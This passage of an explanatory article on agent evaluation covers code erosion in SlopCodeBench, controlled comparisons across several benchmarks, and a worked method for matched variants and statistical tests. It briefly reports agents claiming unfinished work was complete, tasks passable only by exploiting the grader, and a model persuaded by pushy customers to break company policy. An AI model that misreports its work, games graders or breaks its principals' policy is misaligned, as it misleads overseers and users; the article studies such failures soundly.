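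Only `find_matches` is above the limit, so erosion is 72 ÷ 100 = 72%. If the agent adds more languages inside this function and it grows to a CC of 18 and 49 lines, its mass becomes 126 and erosion rises to 82%. If the agent splits it into two functions with CCs of 7 and 6, erosion falls to zero. Removing two branches from the original function would also reduce erosion to zero, since a CC of 10 is not above the limit. The measure can therefore change sharply in a small program.

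Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 increased from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The function accepted seven options, each in two formats, and the agent wrote a separate pair of branches for each option, although one shared function could have handled them all.

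### Human projects and better prompts

To find out whether human code deteriorates in the same way, the researchers measured up to 30 versions of each of 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in the latest versions of the human projects and 0.68 at the agents' checkpoints. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, was 0.19 in human code and 0.44 in agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects and 77% of the agents' attempts, and it typically rose about a fifth as fast per step in the human projects.

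The difference in speed is hard to interpret because the steps are not equivalent. An agent adds a substantial feature at each checkpoint, often to a small program, whereas two sampled versions of a human project could differ by a single bug fix or several years of work. The human projects were also different programs, so a fairer comparison would have people write and extend the same 36 programs.

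The agents' code also depended heavily on the prompt. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid huge functions, long chains of conditions and unnecessary code. The table compares the results from this prompt with those from the basic prompt.

| Model | Erosion | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% | 60.7% → 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% | 62.8% → 61.2% |
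| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% | 66.8% → 63.3% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded on average than the human projects. A "plan-first" prompt, which asked agents to plan before writing code, also reduced erosion, but by less. Both prompts improved the code from the start, but its quality still generally declined at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

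### Starting from clean code

The agents' pass rates and code quality fell together, but this doesn't show that the code caused the failures, because later stages may be harder. In the search tool, for example, matching code by its structure is harder than matching text, whatever program the agent starts with. Large extensions can be difficult even on established projects. *RoadmapBench* (2026) asked agents to add the features of a new version to an open-source project, starting from the old version's code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 39.1% of the tasks.

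To control for this, an evaluator could give the same agent the stage 5 specification twice, once with its own stage 4 program and once with a well-organized reference program that passes all the tests for stages 1 to 4. If the agent did equally badly with both, stage 5 would be hard in itself, but if it did much better with the reference program, something about its own program would be contributing to its failures.

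Orlanski and colleagues didn't run this control because replacing an agent's program with reference code would break the link between its early decisions and later results. Their choice makes sense for measuring how agents' code changes, but it leaves the cause of the failures unclear.

In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the control on 26 tasks of their own, with 5 to 15 rounds each. When 13 agents started from reference code, their average pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% in rounds 3 to 8, so those rounds did not get steadily harder. When agents had to build on their own code, the rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3 and 21.3% in round 5, even though they had four attempts.

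Much of this fall comes from the scoring, because an attempt ended at its first failure and all later rounds counted as zero. An agent with a 55% chance of passing each round would get through five rounds in only 5% of single attempts (0.55⁵), even if its earlier code didn't make later rounds harder. Allowing four attempts raises that figure, as does the concentration of successes on easier tasks, so the observed 21.3% is not clear evidence that earlier code did harm.

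Of the cases where at least one attempt passed round 3, 79% (21.3 ÷ 26.9) also had one that passed round 5, or about 89% per round. This fairly high rate is why the falling scores can't be read as a growing handicap. It doesn't mean that agents' own code was better than the reference, because these cases favour strong agents and easy tasks.

Shen and colleagues also report that when agents started from reference code instead of their own, they could pass 57.0% of the rounds they had failed. In round 1, where there is no earlier code to replace, they passed only 15.0%, which is effectively the pass rate from retrying the same task. The rise to 59.0% by round 7 suggests that the starting code mattered, but the later failures appear to include rounds that agents never reached. Agents also kept their conversation when they built on their own code, so the code was not the only difference between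 the two tests.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents continue after a failure. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones and scores agents on how many new features work and how much existing behaviour they break. Scores were above 80% when each milestone started from the project's real code, but no higher than 38.03% when agents built on their own changes. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both tests, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

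The scores probably exaggerate the effect, however. A milestone has about 17 tests for new features on average and 6,218 for existing behaviour. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests, but a fault from an earlier milestone still breaks 100 of the old ones. The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision:

recall = 17 ÷ 17 = 100%

precision = (17 + 1) ÷ (17 + 100 + 1) = 15%

score = 2 × 100% × 15% ÷ (100% + 15%) = 26%

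The researchers' analysis of spreading errors suggests that an old fault keeps counting against the agent's score until the agent repairs it. If so, a single mistake can ruin the scores for several milestones of otherwise good work. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate while the damage to existing behaviour accumulated.

Besides being clean, real project code is public, so a model may have seen both the starting code and the next change in training. A remembered change would fit the real project better than a program the agent had already altered. Using projects written after the models were trained would remove this advantage.

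### Faulty code and badly organized code

Reference code has fewer bugs than an agent's own code and is usually better organized. SlopCodeBench's measure of erosion concerns organization, but the evidence that poor organization caused failures is weak. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was −0.018, which is practically zero. Program length was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.212. Differences between problems could hide a stronger effect within each one.

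The anti-slop prompt is a more direct test of whether erosion causes failures, because it changed the code. It cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, yet the model's strict, isolated and core rates all fell. The prompt may have distracted the model from other requirements, and some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Still, if erosion had caused most of the failures, reducing it this much should have raised the scores. Erosion was slightly associated with a higher cost at the next checkpoint (a correlation of 0.167), so badly organized code may make agents do more work without often making them fail.

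*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that hidden bugs cause trouble. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, received the same request from two starting points. One was clean code with no work done on the request, and the other was a different agent's attempt, submitted as finished but still failing some hidden tests. On tasks from DeepSWE, a collection of programming requests, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when agents started from the failed attempt.

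Half of these attempts already passed at least 98.4% of the tests, so there was often little left to fix. But the agents tended to trust the existing work. In 58.9% to 88.2% of their failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. An agent in SlopCodeBench is in a similar position at each checkpoint because it sees its earlier program without knowing which hidden tests that program failed. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues asked agents to finish another agent's work rather than extend their own.

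To separate bugs from poor organization, an evaluator could add a third starting point by repairing the agent's own program until it passed every earlier test, while leaving its long functions and duplicated code in place. If the agent then did as well as with the reference code, bugs would explain the handicap. If it still did worse, poor organization would be the more likely cause. The repairs would have to be small to avoid reorganizing the program too.

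### Newer models on longer projects

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models on 69 projects with a total of 574 steps. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then updates it through to version 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36.7% and 6.9%. On version upgrades like the Lua project, which are the most similar to SlopCodeBench, no model completed every step in more than 8.8% of its runs. The tasks still differ too much from SlopCodeBench for these results to measure progress since GPT-5.5.

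Agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a pass, compared with 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad code leading to more failures may explain this gap, but so could differences in difficulty between projects. Suppose an agent passes 90% of steps in half of the projects and 10% in the other half, and no step affects the next. It would then pass 82% of steps that follow a pass and 18% of those that follow a failure, because most passes come from the easier projects.

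Many runs also went wrong before the agent had much of its own work to extend. Over the first fifth of the steps, an average of only 34.9% of runs had passed everything so far. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, wrote a program for laying out web pages that passed all the public tests but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests included only two layouts with such elements, and the hidden tests included 22. Better-organized code would not have corrected the agent's misunderstanding of the specification.

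Zeng and colleagues have a reference solution for every step, so they could start each step from clean code and measure how much the agent's earlier work matters. They leave this control to future work.

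## Designing variants that separate brittleness from other causes of failure

The table compares the seven cases. A "control" here is any comparison that helped isolate the cause of failure, not just a control variant.

| Case | What the evaluators changed | Control | Best rival explanation | Have newer systems overcome it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | One feature, such as the coin's position or the opponent's movement | Yes: fresh agents trained on the changed game, or human players | Some changes made the game harder or removed the usual source of points | Partly: more varied training levels cured the coin failure |
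| Robot arms | Object positions or the instruction | Yes: restyled objects and reworded instructions | The arm could not locate objects far from their training positions | Partly: one later model passed 57% of each kind |
| Maths problems | A condition, so that the usual method failed | Yes: simple versions | The hard versions needed more advanced maths | Unknown: the tested models date from 2024 or earlier |
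| Tower of Hanoi | The number of disks | Partly: some prompts included the algorithm | Small error rates over many moves, and output limits | Yes, when software asked for one move at a time |
| Security challenges | Names, idle code and encryption | Partly: single changes as well as combinations | More work within a fixed token limit | Unclear: newer agents still struggled with larger programs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and layouts of later levels | Not for the wrong theory; two harnesses for later models | Lost memory | Yes, with a harness that preserved more memory |
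| SlopCodeBench | The requirements for the agent's own program | No, but later studies used clean starting code | Harder stages, and hidden bugs from earlier ones | No: newer models rarely finished similar projects |

The evidence of brittleness is most convincing where the agent kept doing the original task after it had changed. Game characters ran past the moved coin, a robot arm reached for an object that was no longer there, and maths models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem. Difficulty or bad luck would rarely produce those errors. Failures on long puzzles, obfuscated programs and growing codebases are weaker evidence, because a slip or a token limit can also make an agent with a sound method fail.

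Researchers could look at the training levels or demonstrations to see why the game agents and robot arms learned their narrow paths. Evaluators rarely know what a leading language model trained on, so they usually have to look for narrow paths in its trajectories.

A newer system's success doesn't show why an older one failed. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a robot-arm system whose training puts every object at a random position and angle, moves tasks into other scenes and rewords every instruction. As objects move away from their usual places, its performance declines far more slowly than pi0.5's in the same harness. This suggests that varied training helps, but the two systems also differ in design. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, changing only the harness removed many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures.

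### From a successful run to a variant and a control

An invented office task shows how an evaluator could avoid the main problems in these cases. The agent has to send a customer a quote for 40 desk chairs, using the price list the sales director approved. The folder contains four price lists, A to D, and an approvals log, which shows that the director approved list D on 6 August. The chairs are £125 each on list D, so the correct quote is £5,000. List D also happens to be the newest.

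The evaluator first runs the unchanged task several times, because an agent that passed by luck can fail even an identical rerun, so its failure on a harder variant would not by itself show brittleness. Five passes in a row are a reasonable minimum, though an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time would still manage this in 5% of cases.

Next, the evaluator reads the successful trajectories. Suppose the agent sorts the folder by date, opens the top list and writes the quote without looking at the log. The evaluator writes down a prediction that the agent will quote from the wrong list if the approved one is no longer the newest. Doing this before testing the variant is important because a failure is easy to explain afterwards.

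The trajectories suggest what the agent relies on but can't prove it, because an agent could open the log and still choose by date. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise against drawing causal conclusions from trajectories without an experiment. Here, the experiment is a variant that swaps the dates of lists C and D and changes nothing else, while the control variant swaps the dates of A and B.

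| | Base task | Variant | Control variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 3 March | 3 March | 12 May |
| List B | 12 May | 12 May | 3 March |
| List C (£120 per chair) | 20 June | 4 August | 20 June |
| List D (£125 per chair, approved) | 4 August | 20 June | 4 August |
| Correct quote | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Quote from the newest list | £5,000 | £4,800 | £5,000 |

An agent that checks the log has no extra work in the variant. The control shows whether swapping dates itself causes problems, for example by damaging a file. It also provides a baseline for reruns, because an agent that succeeded on the base task by luck can fail either new version.

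If the evaluator also moved list D into a subfolder, a failure could mean that the agent chose by date or that it didn't find the file. A pass on this variant is evidence only against choosing by date. An agent that always opens the last list in alphabetical order would choose D in all three versions, so testing for that would require a variant with different file names.

One task is too few to measure how often this happens, so the evaluator writes 100 tasks with the same structure. In each, the agent has to find the valid document, such as a contract template, travel policy or staff rota. Each task has its own variant and control.

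### Confirming that the variant is solvable

Before testing the agent, the evaluator runs a reference solution on every version, as Honarvar and colleagues did for their rewritten security challenges. The solution should use only information that the agent has. In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay on designing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) warns that a solution that jumps straight to the answer may depend on something only the author knows. The solution should therefore open the log, find list D and calculate the price, rather than just write "£5,000". The evaluator should also submit an empty file and a quote for £4,800 to check that the grader rejects both.

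These checks catch many faults. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly, from the development of the third version of Terminal-Bench. They sorted the tasks by what the evidence could support:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
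| Agents could pass only by exploiting the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence that the task was solvable | 21 |
| Unsolved, with a working reference solution and none of these faults | 78 |

In one of the tasks with technical faults, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent did any substantial work. A leaderboard would show the same 0% for this task as for one that agents worked on at length but failed.

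Even some of the 78 remaining tasks may not be hard. For 53 of them, the researchers had only one run of the reference solution, and requiring two would leave 25 tasks. A working solution also doesn't show what stopped the agents, which may have spent most of their time installing software. With a variant of a solved task, agents have already passed the base task in the same environment, so any new fault probably lies in what the evaluator changed.

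The harness and budget also have to be the same for both versions, since changing the harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores by at least 35 points. An equal token limit can still lower scores on a variant that takes more reading, so the evaluator should raise the limit until few runs of either version reach it.

### Testing the difference

Suppose the agent attempts each of the 100 variants and 100 controls once. It fails 20 tasks only in the variant and 8 only in the control. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, ignores the tasks with the same result in both versions, because they don't indicate which version is harder. It uses the 28 that differ:

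statistic = (20 − 8)² ÷ (20 + 8) = 144 ÷ 28 = 5.1

If the variant were no harder for this agent than the control, each of the 28 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side. A large-sample approximation then gives about a 2% chance (p ≈ 0.02) of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, and an exact calculation gives 3.6%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions a compromise for small samples, called mid-p, which gives 2.4%. All three are below the usual 5% threshold.

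Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the agent also failed 20 tasks in both versions, its failure rates would be 40% and 28%. A test that treated the two versions as unrelated sets of tasks would give a p-value of about 0.07. Across 40 pairs of models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired test.

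Even so, if the true rates were 20% and 8%, a test with 100 tasks would give a significant result only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 150 tasks. Running each task several times also helps. For a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison can detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, or 2 to 4 points after averaging repeated runs. The evaluator should then compare each task's average success rate, because five runs of one task don't count as five separate tasks.

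The result is good evidence that the agent does worse when the approved list isn't the newest, by an estimated 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 22). Brittleness may not explain all 20 failures unique to the variant, since the agent also failed eight tasks only in the control. The comparison doesn't test narrow paths that don't involve dates. Other differences between the two versions could also have contributed to the effect. For example, the approved list looks out of date only in the variant, and a careful agent might stop to ask whether the approval still holds.

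The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are really 20 templates, each with five sets of names and numbers. If the differences within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean difference would be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the test assumes. The statistic would fall from 5.1 to 1.7, and p would rise to about 0.19. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual large-sample formulas with fewer than a few hundred questions, and also discusses the problem of groups of related questions.

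Testing many predictions also raises the risk of a false positive. An evaluator who tests ten unrelated features that have no effect has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level.

### Checking where the agents failed

The evaluator then reads the failures. Suppose that in 14 of the 20 failures unique to the variant, the agent used the newest document, as predicted, and in the other six it made an arithmetic error or ran out of tokens. The 14 predicted failures fit the estimated effect of 12 tasks well. If only three failures matched the prediction, the evaluator would need another explanation, such as the agent stopping to ask about the old date.

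Bercovich uses the term "crux alignment" for checking whether agents fail at the thing the task's author says makes it hard. If they fail at something else, the task is hard for the wrong reason. For example, a grader may reject a correct amount because it includes a dollar sign. Some task authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until agents fail, which makes the task unclear without making the work harder.

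Pass rates don't reveal these faults. Among tasks that reviewers rejected from Terminal-Bench, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found an average pass rate of 17% for those with unclear instructions, 18% for those with broken or unstable setups, and 10% for those that were too hard or had too narrow a grader.

Bercovich also considers it suspicious when several agents give the same wrong answer, because this often points to a fault in the task. In the price-list test, however, the evaluator had predicted the wrong answer of £4,800. The evaluator can check whether the task is at fault by temporarily adding a hint, such as "use the list named in the approvals log". If the agent then quotes £5,000 and passes, it can use the log and the grader accepts the correct answer. If it still fails, the evaluator should look for a fault in the files or the grader.

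The hint can't show whether the original instruction was clear. To check that, the evaluator could ask people who prepare quotes for a living which list they would use. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose testing a series of hints, planned in advance, with everything else held fixed, but they have not yet run this experiment.

With hundreds of trajectories, the evaluator may need a language model to do much of the reading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving the model the full instructions and a written rule for each label, then comparing its labels with human labels on trajectories not used to develop the rule. They also recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in passes as well as in failures. If the agent sorted the folder by date just as often when it passed the variant as when it failed, sorting alone would not explain the failures.

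Applying the method to the airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow company policy, revealed faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models, the rate at which they pass the same task five times in a row, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average pass^5 of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

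The search began with tasks that agents almost always failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. The researchers did check each task by hand, and an earlier review by another group had found errors in 24 of the same 50 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but in the trajectories, customers who pushed for an exception were about four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy as they were to persuade Gemini 2.5 Flash. An evaluator could create a new variant by replacing the polite customer with a pushy one in tasks that GPT-4 Turbo passes.

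Kirgis and colleagues defend reading trajectories on the grounds that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, which depends on whether its success would survive a small change. They are replying to the objection that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still succeeded. Running the agent on matched variants tests whether its success survives a change more directly than reading trajectories does, but the evaluator needs the trajectories to decide which change to make.

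Another objection is that a language model may misjudge long trajectories and is expensive to use. The researchers argue that looking for a specific behaviour is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few trajectories carefully is more useful than doing extra runs. Their argument is plausible for choosing a variant, but measuring the variant's effect still takes many runs.

### Adjustable difficulty in WebForge

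Some test generators let evaluators set the difficulty of a task in advance. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, describe one that creates small websites and tasks for agents that use a browser. It sets seven aspects of each task at one of three levels:

- the number of page changes
- the number of options to consider on a page
- the number of interactions on a page, such as filling in form fields
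- the need to interpret images
- the amount of information to search through
- the amount of reasoning or calculation
- the risk of a mistake that the agent can't undo

These levels determine which of three tiers a task belongs to. A task in the third tier, for example, has at least two aspects at the highest level and two at the middle level. Across 14 setups, average success fell from 73.9% in the first tier to 54.8% in the second and 28.1% in the third.

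The tiers clearly differ in difficulty, but comparing them tells the evaluator little about brittleness because they contain different tasks on different websites. If an agent fails a top-tier task, it usually hasn't passed an easier version of the same task, so the evaluator can't ask what an earlier success depended on.

It is also hard to tell which aspect caused a drop, because the aspects tend to rise together. Their average correlation is about 0.5, and the correlation between page changes and reasoning is 0.75. Some groups are also very small. Only 13 tasks have the highest level of risk, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 23.1% on them means it passed three.

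One comparison in the study does use matched tasks. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro with and without screenshots. Without them, it received only the text and structure of each page, and its success rate was 6 points lower in the first tier and 23 points lower in the third. Because the tasks were the same, their difficulty can't explain these drops, which show how much the model relied on the images.

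An evaluator could create matched variants from the same websites. In one task, the agent must book a wedding venue on a Saturday in May when the price is low and the white roses are in full bloom. It reads the prices from a colour-coded calendar and the flowering times from a chart. A matched variant would keep the website and the correct date, 16 May, but also print the prices as text. If an agent repeatedly passed this version but failed the original, it probably had trouble reading the calendar.

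Editing the existing website would be safer than generating a new one, because about a quarter of WebForge's generated tasks failed its own solvability check.

### Robustness scores for general changes

The price-list variant tests a single prediction about one narrow path. Rabanser and colleagues instead apply general changes to every task, without first asking what the agent relies on. They reword instructions, change data formats, and simulate technical faults such as timeouts. They score each kind of change by dividing the agent's accuracy with the change by its accuracy without it, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. The overall robustness score is the average of the three.

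GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction, imitating the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users, to test the effect of wording. A test of data formats might change a flight's departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", rename the field and put the whole reply inside another layer of data. The standard setting makes several such changes at once, so a failure doesn't show which one mattered.

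Most models scored close to the maximum on the technical-fault test, but the test may have been mild. According to the published procedure, the software selects 20% of calls for a fault and then retries each up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would return a fault to the agent.

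The cap at 1 also biases the scores slightly downward, because it removes lucky gains but keeps unlucky losses. An agent that the changes didn't affect would therefore average a little below 1.

Robustness had no consistent relationship with difficulty on GAIA, a collection of assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty. This is some evidence that the two are separate, although scores near the maximum make a relationship hard to detect. Removing the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench raised accuracy but didn't consistently raise robustness, so those faults can't be the main reason for the low robustness scores.

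An average over several kinds of change can hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 1 for faults, 1 for formats and 0.7 for wording averages 0.9. The same happens in LIBERO-PRO, where a robot arm can raise its average by repeating a memorized movement, which is enough to pass the tests with restyled objects and reworded instructions. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) averages the results of those tests with the results for moved objects and new tasks, but also reports each kind separately. *RageVLA* compares the official total with an average for moved objects and new tasks alone.

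Robustness scores are most useful for finding weaknesses to investigate. If an agent scores poorly on reworded instructions, the evaluator can read its trajectories, predict which words it relies on and change only those.

### When published variants enter training

Once variants are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. An agent may memorize the published versions, or it may learn to handle similar changes in general. *RageVLA* trained for general handling, using the same kinds of change as LIBERO-PRO, such as moved objects and reworded instructions, but none of its layouts, object pairs or instructions.

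An arm that can handle moved objects is more useful, so this kind of training is not cheating. But the scores no longer show how the arm would respond to a kind of change its developers didn't prepare it for. The researchers tested more directly what the system relies on by changing the object positions it received as input. Its behaviour changed even in LIBERO's original layouts, whereas an arm that only replayed memorized movements would have ignored the new positions.

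An evaluator can detect memorization by keeping some variants private and comparing results on the public and private ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that can generate new versions by renaming fields, reordering data or adding faults. Fresh versions make memorizing answers less useful, but an agent can still learn the pattern they share, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin was always on the right.

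The price-list test could have this problem too, because an agent trained on the 100 office tasks might learn to always open the approvals log and trust its entries. To test for this, the evaluator could add an email, sent after the last entry in the log, in which the director withdraws approval from list D and approves list C. In the control, the director would send an email of the same length about list A, which nobody uses any more.
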